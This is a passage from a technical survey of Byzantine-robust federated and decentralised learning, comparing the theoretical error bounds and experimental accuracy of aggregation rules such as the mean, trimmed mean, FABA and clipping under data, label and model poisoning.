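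Instability is an upper limit on the generalisation error, which may be much smaller. To show that the difference can affect new data, they construct a distribution with one data point per worker for which the generalisation error is exactly the instability divided by 4(n − f). With six honest workers, it is 1/24 of the instability. When at least a third of the workers are poisoned, the generalisation error under the worst model poisoning exceeds that under any data poisoning by a factor of at least order

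(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)).

This is about 2.1 for four poisoned workers among ten, and it grows roughly as √n when nearly half of the workers are poisoned.

They also ran this construction numerically with 15 workers, one to seven of them poisoned. The measured generalisation error under data poisoning closely followed the theoretical upper bound. A tailored model-poisoning attack caused a clearly larger error for every number of attackers, including when they made up less than a third of the workers. Since the data was built to produce the effect, the experiment confirms the calculation but does not show how large the gap is on ordinary data.

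### Why the equal optimisation errors still stand

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that data poisoning and model poisoning have the same best achievable optimisation error. In the ten-worker example, the honest 1s and −1s cancel in the first run, so the training loss Q(θ) is 0 for every θ, and the optimisation error is 0 whatever the final model is. The attackers can still choose the final model and make it depend on one data point.

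Optimisation bounds concern a single training run, while stability analysis compares two runs whose data differ in one point. A poisoned dataset is the same in both runs, so its gradients can differ only when the models do. A model-poisoning attacker, however, can behave differently as soon as it notices the changed data point.

The stability results also do not show that every algorithm generalises worse under model poisoning. An algorithm that always returns the starting model is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Under data poisoning, plain averaging is as stable as training without attackers, as Boudou and colleagues note, yet its optimisation error can be arbitrarily large. Users care about the total error on new data, and a different rule might have a slightly larger optimisation error but much better stability. A lower bound on the instability of one algorithm does not limit the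 total error of others. For identically distributed data, the results of Yin and colleagues show that the trimmed mean keeps the total error near its optimal order under both attacks, at least for strongly convex losses. The stability bounds do not settle whether some method can do the same when workers' data differ.

The results give a practical reason to verify the workers' computations. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a worker prove that its message follows from a dataset it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. Attackers could then no longer choose their messages in response to what the honest workers send. They could still corrupt data, so the server would still need a robust aggregation rule.

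### Many workers with little data each

Attackers contribute most to the lower bound of Yin and colleagues when each worker has little data. Yu and Fang (2026), in *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, study this case for data poisoning. Each worker has too few data points to recognise false ones, but all the workers together have enough to learn the task once the poisoned data is found. Yu and Fang measure the damage by the attack loss, which is the error of the trained model minus that of the best model in its class.

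For n workers with m data points each, all from one distribution, the proposed method guarantees an attack loss of order

√(1/m) + √(d/(nm)),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (VC dimension) of the model class, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of points that the models can divide into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3.

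The method detects poisoned workers before it trains the actual model:

1. The server and the workers train a discriminator, a model whose output differs as much as possible between the workers' datasets.
2. The server lowers the weight of workers whose datasets give outputs far from the majority's. It repeats these two steps with new discriminators and then fixes the weights.
3. The server trains the actual model with the weighted average of the workers' gradients.

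Suppose the discriminator flags 20% of honest data points and each worker holds 25 points. The share flagged at an honest worker then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. A worker with 80% flagged stands out, but one with 28% does not. Poisoning can go undetected when its effect is within this random variation, which shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of points per worker.

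Yu and Fang prove that no method can guarantee an attack loss below order √(1/m), where m is the number of samples per worker. This bound does not depend on the VC dimension d, but the guarantee for the paper's method also has a term of order √(d/(nm)), where n is the number of workers. The guarantee matches the lower bound only in the limit of infinitely many workers, when this term disappears. A linear classifier of images with 784 pixels has a VC dimension of 785. With 25 images per worker, √(d/(nm)) is about 0.056 for 10,000 workers and 0.0056 for a million, while √(1/m) stays at 0.2.

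When the workers' data differ, both the guarantee and the lower bound gain a term √(1/γ), where a smaller γ means the data differ more. Adding workers or giving each worker more data does not reduce this term.

Yu and Fang describe the method as insensitive to model size, but this holds only in the limit of infinitely many workers. With finitely many, the VC dimension still matters, and for linear classifiers it equals the number of parameters. The match between the upper and lower bounds also assumes a fixed poisoned share, since neither rate contains δ. With no poisoned workers, the attack loss would vanish as the number of workers grows, so a lower bound of √(1/m) can't hold for arbitrarily small shares. The guarantee may be far from the best possible when only a few workers are poisoned.

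The method also depends on workers following the protocol. Its last step is a weighted mean, which a single arbitrary vector can ruin. A model-poisoning attacker could also report false discriminator outputs to keep its weight high.

A low attack loss does not rule out a successful targeted attack, so Yu and Fang also limit what they call the effective poison rate. This rate measures how easily models of the given class can distinguish the data that effectively trains the model from honest data. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attackers flipped labels or planted backdoors. Their method had higher test accuracy than Krum, the geometric median and an iterative filter, and attacks against it succeeded less often.

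## What changes when a poisoned worker can do only limited damage?

The optimality results so far assume that a poisoned worker can change its vector by any amount. An attacker who can only mislabel data has less power, and Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that robust rules are too conservative for this case. They prove that when honest workers hold very different data, the plain mean has an error of the best possible order against mislabeling, even though a single arbitrary vector can ruin it.

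Label poisoning is a restricted form of data poisoning. A poisoned worker may have any share of its labels changed, but its inputs stay correct and it runs the prescribed program. The size of the attack, A, is the largest distance, over all models, between a poisoned worker's exact gradient and the average gradient of the honest workers.

### How far a false label can move a gradient

The main example is softmax regression, a linear classifier that gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the model gives an image probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes. The gradient has one block per class. Each block is the image's vector of pixel values, a, multiplied by that class's probability, with a subtracted if the class is the label.

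| Label | Multiplier of a, class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 (false) | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.9 |

The false label adds the vector a to one block of the gradient and subtracts it from another, so the gradient moves by √2·‖a‖. This distance does not depend on the probabilities, and the attacker cannot increase it without changing the image.

Regression has no such limit, because its labels are numbers and the attacker can choose a false number of any size. An attack on regression can therefore be unbounded even when the inputs are clean.

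For softmax regression with non-negative inputs, such as pixel values, Peng and colleagues prove that A ≤ 2√K·M. Here K is the number of classes, and M is the length of a worker's average input vector, taken for the worker where it is longest. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, extend the idea to other classifiers trained with the same loss, called cross-entropy. If a poisoned worker relabels at most a share r of its data, they show that

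A = H + √2·r·Γ

is a valid limit. H is how far the worker's gradient would lie from the honest average with correct labels, and Γ limits how fast the class scores change with the parameters. A neural network may have no such Γ over all possible parameters, but the bound needs one only in the region that training visits.

### Why honest workers can be just as far apart

A is large or small relative to ξ, the largest distance of any honest gradient from the honest average. When all workers draw from the same data, ξ is small and a worker with flipped labels stands out. Honest workers also send very different gradients when each holds a single class. A worker with only 3s pushes the model to classify every image as a 3, and a worker with 6s labelled as 3s has much the same effect.

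Peng and colleagues make this precise by evaluating the gradients at θ = 0, where every class has probability 1/K. If each of R honest workers holds one class that no other honest worker has, then ξ is at least

(1 − 1/R)·(1 − 1/K)·M,

provided that M is now taken over the honest workers only. For nine honest workers and ten classes, this is 0.8M, while the upper bound on A is about 6.3M. If honest and poisoned workers have inputs of similar size, A is therefore at most about eight times ξ. That is enough to say that A is at most of the same order as ξ, but a factor of eight can decide which rule is better. In the experiments, the measured values of A and ξ were close to each other when each worker held one class.

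### The error of the mean and of three robust rules

The error of the mean follows from one line of arithmetic. If m is the honest average and p is the average of the poisoned vectors, the mean of all vectors is

(1 − δ)·m + δ·p = m + δ·(p − m).

The aggregate misses the honest average by at most δA. With exact gradients and a suitable step size, the squared gradient norm of the honest average loss then settles at or below δ²A². This holds even if more than half of the workers are poisoned, because limiting A removes the breakdown point at one half.

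Peng and colleagues describe a robust rule by a coefficient ρ, where the rule's output is at most ρ times as far from the honest average as the furthest honest vector is. Gradient descent with such a rule has a residual error of order ρ²ξ². The first version of their proof, from 2024, covers exact gradients and has a constant of 10 for both the mean and the robust rules. The 2025 version adds gradient noise and worker momentum, and both constants become 15.

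The next table compares the errors when A is of the same order as ξ. FABA removes the vector furthest from the current average, repeats this until it has removed f vectors, and averages the rest. The numerical columns set A = ξ = 1 and ignore constants.

| Rule | Residual error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned | Guarantee holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | δ²ξ² | 0.010 | 0.09 | any share below 1 |
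| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 | shares below 1/2 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 | shares below 1/3 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.10 | 0.30 | shares below 1/2 |

When the poisoned share is small, the first three rules have errors of the same order. The mean's advantage grows with the share, because the trimmed mean's error increases without limit as the share approaches one half, and FABA's does so as the share approaches one third.

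The table makes centred clipping look worse than it is. The rule's error of order δξ² arises when poisoned vectors lie far enough away to be clipped. In the theorem, the clipping radius is 2√((1 − δ)/δ) times the largest distance of an honest vector from the honest average. That multiple is six when the poisoned share δ is 10%, and it is never less than two. If no poisoned vector lies further from the honest average than the furthest honest one, the rule clips nothing and returns exactly the mean, so it has the same error as the mean.

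The table, on the other hand, understates the trimmed mean's error because it omits a factor in the proven ρ², the smaller of the number of parameters and the number of honest workers. The earlier example of 100 honest workers, each with a gradient in its own coordinate, shows that the factor is needed. The trimmed mean's squared error there was 1, while the table's formula gives 0.01. The plain mean's squared error is only about 0.0001.

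Something similar happens when each worker holds one class. Only the worker with images of the digit 3 sends a gradient that raises the score for 3 on those images. Its value is therefore the most extreme in many coordinates, and the trimmed mean drops it, discarding what the model needs to learn that digit even if the attacker does nothing unusual.

### Why larger attacks stop helping

The lower bound of Peng and colleagues on the squared gradient norm, given earlier without its constant, is

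(1/8) · δ² · min{A², ξ²}.

The proof again uses the two-situation argument. The unusual workers' gradients must lie within A of the honest average if their labels are false, and within ξ if their labels are genuine. The server can confuse the two situations only if both conditions hold, which is why the smaller limit appears.

If A is at most of order ξ, the mean matches this bound. If A is much larger, the bound stops increasing with A, but the mean's error keeps growing.

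In the first lower bound's example of ten workers, eight with 0 and two with 2, the mean's worst excess loss was 0.08 and the trimmed mean's was 0.125. The trimmed mean's worst case occurs when the 2s are genuine and the false values are 0s, only 0.5 away from the honest average. Its error comes from discarding honest data, so a weak attack is enough to produce it.

Now suppose the attacker replaces the 2s with 2,000. The mean rises to 400, and its excess loss is 80,000. The trimmed mean stays at 0, the correct value. With ξ = 1.5, as in the original example, two honest workers could not hold 2,000, so the server can conclude that these values are false.

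The following table gives the worst excess loss over all arrangements of ten workers with two poisoned and ξ = 1.5, for several limits on A.

| Limit on A | Mean | Trimmed mean | Smallest loss any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2,000 | 80,000 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The last column comes from the harsher arrangement of six 0s, two 2s and two −2s, in which the false pair is 2.5 from the honest average. For smaller A, the values shrink in proportion.

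The general calculation works for poisoned shares up to one third. As long as

A ≤ ξ/(1 − 2δ),

no method can guarantee a squared gradient norm below δ²A². With exact gradients, the mean achieves this value, so it is optimal down to the constant factor and not just in order. Above the threshold, the smallest guaranteed value stays at δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)², which the trimmed mean achieves for models with one parameter. The threshold is 1.25ξ when 10% of the workers are poisoned and 1.67ξ when 20% are.

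In models with many parameters, the trimmed mean may do worse than that. FABA's coefficient does not depend on the number of parameters, so FABA can still achieve an error of order δ²ξ² against attacks of any size, provided that the poisoned share is well below one third.

Unlimited attacks thus rule out the mean, but increasing the damage a poisoned worker can do beyond the threshold does not raise the error that the best rules can guarantee. This holds only while most workers are honest, because the unavoidable error has no limit once half of them are poisoned.

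### Experiments with flipped labels

Peng and colleagues tested the rules with ten workers, one of them poisoned. They trained softmax regression and a small neural network on the MNIST digits, and a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They divided the data among the workers at random, moderately unevenly, or with one class per worker. In one attack, the poisoned worker changed each label b to 9 − b. In the other, it changed each label to the one to which the current model assigned the lowest probability.

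They compared the mean with the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA and LFighter. LFighter, a defence designed for flipped labels, sorts the workers' gradients into two clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

When each worker held only one class, the mean was the most accurate rule for all three models under both attacks, and the trimmed mean failed completely on the two neural networks. The mean also generally did best in this setting when two or three of the ten workers were poisoned. With moderately uneven data, FABA and LFighter did best. In softmax regression with randomly divided data, the mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules. This agrees with the theory, because A is much larger than ξ when honest workers hold similar data.

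A more detailed experiment on MNIST varied how much the workers' data differed and the share of labels that the poisoned worker flipped. Smaller values of the parameter β mean that the workers' data differ more. The table gives the test accuracy of the small neural network when the poisoned worker flipped all its labels.

| β | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
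| 5 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| 1 | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| 0.1 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 80.5% |
| 0.05 | 85.7% | 89.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 0.03 | 83.1% | 81.5% | 74.4% | 94.0% | 75.1% |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 82.8% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 72.6% |

The mean was best only in the last row. At β = 0.1, where workers' data already differ a lot, it was 11 percentage points behind LFighter. The result for very heterogeneous data therefore does not support a general recommendation to use the mean against flipped labels.

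The mean did better when the poisoned worker flipped only some of its labels. It was the most accurate rule in 15 of the 30 cases where the worker flipped at least a fifth of them. In the most uneven setting, it was the most accurate at every attack strength.

Robust rules can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. At β = 0.01 with no flipped labels, the mean reached 94.6% accuracy, FABA and LFighter about 87%, and the trimmed mean 80.1%. So most of the trimmed mean's drop in accuracy in the last row of the table came from discarding correct data.

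Test accuracy on all ten digits counts errors that the theory's measure, the average loss over honest workers, leaves out. When each of ten workers holds the images of a different digit and one worker is poisoned, no honest worker has correctly labelled images of that worker's digit. A server that identified and excluded the poisoned worker would still have no data from which to learn that digit.

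### When the damage falls on a few honest workers

The guarantee for the mean applies to the average over honest workers, and individual workers may do much worse. Zheng and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, two of them poisoned, and very uneven data. With the plain mean, flipping labels at random lowered the honest workers' average accuracy from 71.5% to 60.6% and the lowest accuracy among them from 54.6% to 37.6%.

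A common remedy is to give more weight to workers with a high loss, since the model serves them poorly. False labels also cause a high loss, however, so this can amplify the attack. FairMean limits the amplification by multiplying each worker's gradient by

1 + c·z/(z + τ),

where z is the worker's current loss and c and τ are positive constants. The weight rises with the loss but never exceeds 1 + c. The server then takes the ordinary mean. If G limits the length of honest gradients, the attack adds at most

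δ²·((1 + c)·A + 2cG)²

to the guaranteed error, which is still proportional to δ². This guarantee applies to the reweighted honest loss, not to the honest average loss.

Under the same attack, FairMean reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, about the same as the plain mean, and 52.0% for the worst-off honest worker. An older fairness method, q-FFL, averaged 60.6% by itself. Combined with the trimmed mean, it averaged only 32.7%, and one honest worker's accuracy was below 1%. Trimming is probably not the only cause of this drop, because the weights in q-FFL can grow without a cap and may spread the honest vectors further apart.

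### Networks without a server

Some systems train without a central server. Each participant, called an agent, keeps its own model and exchanges it with a few neighbours. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) study flipped labels in such networks. Each training round has three steps.

1. Each agent computes a gradient on its own data and updates its model.
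2. It sends the updated model to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It combines these models with its own, using a weighted mean or a robust rule.

The weights in the mean add up to 1 for each receiving agent and for each sending agent. Exchanging models therefore leaves the network's average model unchanged, and only the gradient steps move it. They move it by the plain mean of all agents' gradients, as if a server had collected them. With a suitable step size, the honest agents' models approach each other over time, and the residual error is of order δ²A². This error does not depend on the network's layout, as long as the whole network is connected.

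The error of a robust rule depends on how the network is connected, because each agent sees only its neighbourhood. One poisoned agent among ten is 10% of the network but a third of a neighbourhood of three. Peng and colleagues define the local contamination rate, δ_max, as the largest poisoned share of any honest agent's neighbourhood. In well-connected networks with few poisoned neighbours, the best robust rule they analyse has an error of order δ_max²ξ². This suggests that when A is of the same order as ξ, the weighted mean is better if δ is smaller than δ_max.

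The comparison is supported by a lower bound of order δ_max²·min{A², ξ²} for robust rules that follow any unanimous honest majority. But it remains unproven that robust rules must do worse in a network where δ_max is larger than δ, because δ_max is at most δ in every network constructed in the proof. In the main example, four of eight agents are poisoned, so δ = 1/2, but each honest agent sees only two poisoned agents among six, so δ_max = 1/3.

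The experiments used ten agents, one of them poisoned, and three kinds of network. The agents trained softmax regression on MNIST and a larger neural network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In the most uneven setting, no two agents held the same classes.

In the first network, called a two-castle graph, δ_max was 1/9 and δ was 1/10. The weighted mean was among the best methods when the data was most uneven, while FABA and another filtering rule, IOS, did best when it was moderately uneven. The squares of the two shares differ by a factor of only 1.23, so the gap between the shares can explain little of any difference in accuracy.

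The second network was a line in which the poisoned agent separated the honest agents into two groups. A robust rule that rejects the poisoned agent's model also cuts off communication between the groups, so neither can learn the classes that only the other holds. With the weighted mean, the poisoned agent still passes on information from both sides, because it runs the prescribed program and only its labels are false. When the data were most uneven, the weighted mean was the most accurate method here, and the trimmed mean, FABA, IOS and LFighter lost a great deal of accuracy.

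In the third network, a fan, nine honest agents formed a line and each was also connected to the poisoned agent. An agent at the end of the line had only itself, one honest neighbour and the poisoned agent in its neighbourhood, so δ_max was 1/3. None of the five robust rules in the analysis meets the connectivity condition for its guarantee on this network. The weighted mean again did best when the agents' data were most uneven, but robust rules such as IOS did better when all agents held similar data.

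All these results for the mean require poisoned agents to follow the protocol. On the line, a poisoned agent that sent arbitrary models could ruin the models on both sides.

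## Which other assumptions do the limits rest on?

Most of the earlier results assume that the server knows how many workers are poisoned and has no reliable data of its own. They also assume that honest workers disagree even about the best model, that training may start anywhere, and that the server is honest. Some of these assumptions leave out further difficulties, while others make the limits look stricter than they need to be.

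### When the server misjudges the number of attackers

In practice, a server has to guess f. If its guess is f̂, the trimmed mean drops f̂ values at each end. In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang calculate the effect of a wrong guess.

If the server underestimates the number of poisoned workers, the attackers can make its error as large as they like. Suppose that two of ten workers are poisoned, but the server drops only the highest and lowest values. If both attackers send a million, one of those values is still among the eight that are left and moves their average by about 125,000.

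Chen and colleagues prove that for every f̂ there is a rule that withstands f̂ attackers but has no finite robustness coefficient for any larger number of them. Training with such a rule can diverge from every starting model, even when the loss satisfies the PL condition. The median and the geometric median, however, do not use f̂, and their coefficients stay finite as long as fewer than half of the workers are poisoned.

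A guess that is too high causes a smaller, limited error. Suppose that 5 of 100 workers are poisoned and the server guesses 40. It receives sixty 0s and forty 1s. A rule that is robust to 40 attackers must return 0, because the sixty 0s could be the whole honest group. But if the honest group consists of 95 workers, including all forty with 1s, its average is 0.42 and its variance is 0.24. The squared error is then 0.73 times the variance. In general, the coefficient is at least

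f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With the correct guess of 5, this is only 0.056. Guesses of 10 and 20 give 0.12 and 0.27.

Chen and colleagues reach this order with Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing, but with a constant of 84. The trimmed mean reaches the limit exactly, by the same calculation as before, except that the rule now drops the f̂ smallest honest values instead of f. With exact gradients and B = 0, gradient descent therefore guarantees an excess loss of at most

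(f̂/(n − f − f̂)) · ζ²/(2μ).

This equals the paper's lower bound for training with rules that are robust to f̂ attackers. The bound doesn't cover methods that may return a compromise. In the example, returning the midpoint between 0 and 0.42 would cut the squared error to a quarter if the 1s are genuine, but would give an error of that same size if they are false. Overestimating f therefore causes some error for any method that protects against f̂ attackers.

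The paper also reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers and the trimmed mean, in which the poisoned workers sent random vectors. The table gives the test accuracy.

| Guess f̂ | No attackers, very different data | No attackers, similar data | 4 attackers, very different data | 4 attackers, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
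| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

With four attackers, underestimating their number by one ruined the model. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points when the workers' data differed strongly and by 2 when it was similar.

The last row also shows what a server loses by using the median to avoid guessing. Dropping the seven highest and seven lowest of 16 values leaves the middle two, whose average is the median, so a server that uses the median is in effect making the highest possible guess.

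### When the server has some clean data

A small amount of trusted data on the server can reveal which workers are honest, even when half of them are poisoned. In the earlier example with five workers at 0 and five at M, one clean data point from the same source as the honest data is either 0 or M, which identifies the honest group. Attackers who imitate honest workers still cannot change the server's own data, so the server can distinguish the two situations in the lower-bound proof.

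Real data is noisy, so a small clean dataset gives an imprecise gradient. With N clean data points and d parameters, the gradient's expected squared error can be as large as dσ²/N, where σ² now bounds the variance in any single direction. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by using the clean gradient only where the workers' vectors are least reliable.

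1. The workers send their gradients, and the server computes a gradient g₀ from its clean data.
2. The server discards extremely long vectors. This step mainly simplifies the proof.
3. It finds the p directions in which the remaining vectors vary most. If the variance exceeds a threshold λ in all p directions, the server removes some vectors at random, favouring those that lie far out in these directions. It repeats this step until at least one of the p variances is below the threshold.
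4. It takes the part of the update that lies in the p directions from g₀ and the rest from the average of the remaining vectors.

In the p directions, the squared error is at most pσ²/N instead of dσ²/N. In every other direction, the variance of the remaining vectors is below λ. Suppose a fraction a of these vectors is honest and their average lies a distance D from the average of all remaining vectors. The honest vectors then contribute at least aD² to the variance, so D² is less than λ/a. Even if attackers outnumber the honest workers, they can cause only a limited error in these other directions.

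If n workers hold m data points each, the method's distance from the true gradient is of order

(σ/√(1 − δ)) · (1/√N + 1/√m),

provided that n is at least of order d/(1 − δ). This covers attackers who control a random set of workers. If they can choose their victims after seeing all the gradients, m becomes (1 − δ)m. With 80% of the workers poisoned, σ = 1 and N = m = 100, the two expressions are about 0.45 and 0.72.

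The paper proves minimax lower bounds of the same order, so no method can improve on these rates for the worst distribution. These bounds cannot hold in every setting. If the clean dataset were large enough, the server could ignore the workers and estimate the true gradient as accurately as it liked. The theorem excludes this case by capping N relative to m, and the cap grows with the logarithm of d. If there were no attackers, plain averaging over ever more workers would remove the error. The matching upper and lower bounds are therefore informative only when a substantial share of the workers is poisoned.

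The constants are also large. The squared-error guarantee contains a term of at least 240σ²/((1 − δ)m), which is 12σ² in the example.

In the paper's regression experiments, 400 of 500 workers were poisoned and the server had 50 clean data points. When the model had 20 parameters, the method did about as well as two earlier methods that use clean data, and it did better when the model had 50 or 100. The attackers only sent random vectors or reversed their gradients, so these tests provide little evidence about the worst case. The experiments also used p = 5, while the theorem requires p > 40 for this share of attackers.

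More basically, the clean data must come from the same distribution as all the honest data. In the earlier example of eight workers with 0s and two with 2s, clean data from a source that only produces 0s is consistent with both explanations of the 2s, so the lower bound still applies. If the server instead draws 20 clean points from the honest workers' pooled data, a quarter of them should be 2s when the 2s are genuine, and the chance that all 20 are 0s is only 0.3%.

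Clean data removes the limit due to heterogeneity only if it represents every kind of honest worker. This is hard to arrange in federated learning, where the server cannot see the workers' data.

### When honest workers agree on the best model

The residual error disappears if the honest workers' losses have the 2f-redundancy property, meaning that any n − 2f honest workers determine the same best models as all the honest workers. Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, proved that when the losses are convex and differentiable, this condition is necessary and sufficient.

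For example, suppose that ten workers measure points on the line y = a + bx without error, each at a different x, and the server wants to find a and b. Four workers are poisoned and report false points. The server looks for a line through six of the reported points. The true line passes through the six honest points. Any other line passes through at most one of them, so it contains at most five points even if all four false points lie on it. The server therefore finds the true line even though 40% of the workers are poisoned.

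The general algorithm works in a similar way:

1. Every worker sends its whole loss function to the server.
2. The server looks for a group of n − f workers and a single model that is best for every subgroup of n − 2f of them.
3. It returns that model.

At most f members of the group are poisoned, so at least one of the subgroups is entirely honest. By redundancy, a model that is best for this subgroup is best for all honest workers. The proof of sufficiency does not need convexity, but the search is slow. Even with ten workers and two attackers, there are 45 groups with 28 subgroups each.

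Gupta and Vaidya compare the condition to error-correcting codes, which can repair f wrong symbols if and only if any two codewords differ in at least 2f + 1 places. If two codewords differed in only 2f places, changing f symbols in each could turn both into the same message. The receiver could not tell which codeword was sent, just as the server in the two-situation argument cannot tell which situation it is in.

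With measurement errors, different subgroups give slightly different lines, and redundancy holds only up to a distance ε. A cheaper method that Liu, Gupta and Vaidya analyse drops the f longest gradients in each round and adds up the rest. If the honest losses are L-smooth and their average is μ-strongly convex, the method ends within

(4Lf/(μa)) · ε, with a = 1 − (f/n)·(1 + 2L/μ),

of the best model, as long as a is positive. The answer is exact when ε = 0. But the method tolerates fewer attackers than the slow search, which works for any share below one half. The limit is one third when L/μ = 1 and only 1/21 when L/μ = 10. With one attacker among ten workers and L/μ = 1, the guaranteed distance is 5.7ε, compared with 2ε for an exhaustive search.

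### Models that fit all honest data

Karimireddy and colleagues obtain an exact answer with ordinary training by assuming that the honest workers' disagreement shrinks to zero as their average gradient does. This is the condition with growth rate B, with G set to 0. The average gradient is zero at the best model, so every honest gradient must be zero there too.

The lower bound of order δζ² does not apply when one model fits every honest worker, because its proof relies on unusual workers whose gradients are still nonzero at the best model for the whole honest group. As training approaches a model that fits everyone, the honest vectors move closer together, and the attackers have less variation to hide in.

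The paper's Theorem IV requires

B² < 1/(60cδ),

where c is the constant in the guarantee of the aggregation rule. The squared gradient norm then goes to zero as training continues, even when gradients are noisy. The condition is strict. With c = 1 and B² = 2, it allows fewer than one poisoned worker in 120. The trimmed mean's exact coefficient gives a weaker requirement when gradients are exact. The residual error of κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)) is zero when G = 0, for any poisoned share below 1/(2 + B²), which is one quarter for B² = 2.

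Agreement on one best model is not enough to guarantee a finite error. In the earlier example with flat losses, two honest workers had a loss that was lowest at z, and the other six had the same loss at every θ. The model z was best for all eight, yet no method could bound the error. Redundancy fails here because the six workers with flat losses do not determine the best model on their own.

A short calculation connects the two conditions. Suppose that at some θ the gradients of n − 2f honest workers average to zero, but the average over all n − f honest workers does not. The other f workers must account for the whole average gradient, so the variance is at least (n − 2f)/f times the squared average. If the poisoned share is below 1/(2 + B²), this ratio exceeds B², so no such θ can exist under the assumption. For convex losses, any n − 2f honest workers therefore have the same best models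 as the whole honest group, and redundancy holds. Exact training is possible when no group of f honest workers holds all the information about any direction of the model.

These results concern the training loss. If two hospitals label the same image differently, no model of any size can fit both labels exactly. When many models fit the honest data perfectly, attackers may still influence which one training finds, and some may do worse on new data than others.

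### When training starts from a good model

Adaptive clipping can avoid the lower bound that depends on B if no honest gradient at the starting model is longer than some number r. Allouah and colleagues prove that, under this condition, clipping raises the breakdown point from 1/(2 + B²) to one half.

The theorem guarantees much less about the size of the error. It improves on the earlier lower bound only when B is positive and the poisoned share is just below 1/(2 + B²). For B² = 2, the lower bound is halved only if the share falls short of one quarter by at most one part in 2,880, which requires at least 2,880 workers. That close to the breakdown point, the lower bound on the squared gradient norm is about 180G², so halving it still leaves about 90G².

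The formula also shows that the guaranteed upper bound on the squared gradient norm is always more than 150·r². Without any training, the starting model's squared gradient norm is at most r². The theorem therefore shows that clipping prevents unlimited damage when many workers are poisoned, but it doesn't show that training improves the model.

The experiments give better evidence that it does. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with ten honest workers whose data differed as much as possible and one poisoned worker. The trimmed mean and the geometric median, both applied after nearest-neighbour mixing, reached about 15% accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. With adaptive clipping, both exceeded 85%.

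On CIFAR-10, with very uneven data and one of 17 workers poisoned, clipping raised the geometric median's accuracy from 16.0% to 60.0% and the trimmed mean's from 40.7% to 60.5%. Training without attackers reached 70%.

One experiment tested the role of the starting point by multiplying the usual starting parameters by factors of up to five. With the usual parameters and the most uneven MNIST data, clipping improved accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Its benefit shrank as the starting model got worse and vanished at a factor of five, where accuracy was around 10% with or without clipping. This matches the theory, but training without attackers also failed at a factor of five, so that result cannot show whether clipping itself had stopped working.

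### When workers have no server

Without a server, a poisoned worker can send different messages to different recipients. Existing protocols, called Byzantine broadcast, make all honest workers accept the same message from each sender. Gupta and Vaidya point out that workers can use these protocols to simulate any server-based algorithm if every worker can talk to every other and fewer than a third are poisoned. The guarantees for server-based methods therefore also hold under these conditions. Among ten workers, this allows three attackers, compared with four when there is an honest server.

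The lower bound still holds without a server. In the example with eight 0s and two 2s, workers 1 to 6 are honest, hold the same data and receive the same messages in both situations. They must therefore choose the same model in both, although the right answers differ.

The condition for an exact answer also applies without a server. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (2020) restates that 2f-redundancy is necessary in this setting. It also gives an algorithm that finds the exact answer when 2f-redundancy holds and a quantity called the fault-tolerance margin is positive.

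*Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) shows that when some workers cannot communicate directly, a deterministic algorithm needs both redundancy and a further condition on the network. The line network described earlier suggests why, since a poisoned worker that is the only connection between two honest groups can withhold or change all the information that passes between them.

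Several methods for such networks use clipping, in which each worker moves its model towards those of its neighbours but limits how far any one neighbour can move it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) sets this limit automatically in every round from the distances to the closest neighbours. In the paper's tests on two groups of five honest workers, with one poisoned worker added to each group, the automatic limit worked well against all three attacks.

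*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024) defines a counterpart to the robustness coefficient for these networks. Let zᵢ be the difference between neighbour i's model and the worker's own, and let ωᵢ be the weight of that neighbour. The worker wants the weighted sum of the honest differences. If its poisoned neighbours have a total weight of at most b, a practical form of clipping misses this sum by a squared distance of at most

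2b · Σ ωᵢ‖zᵢ‖², with the sum over the honest neighbours only.

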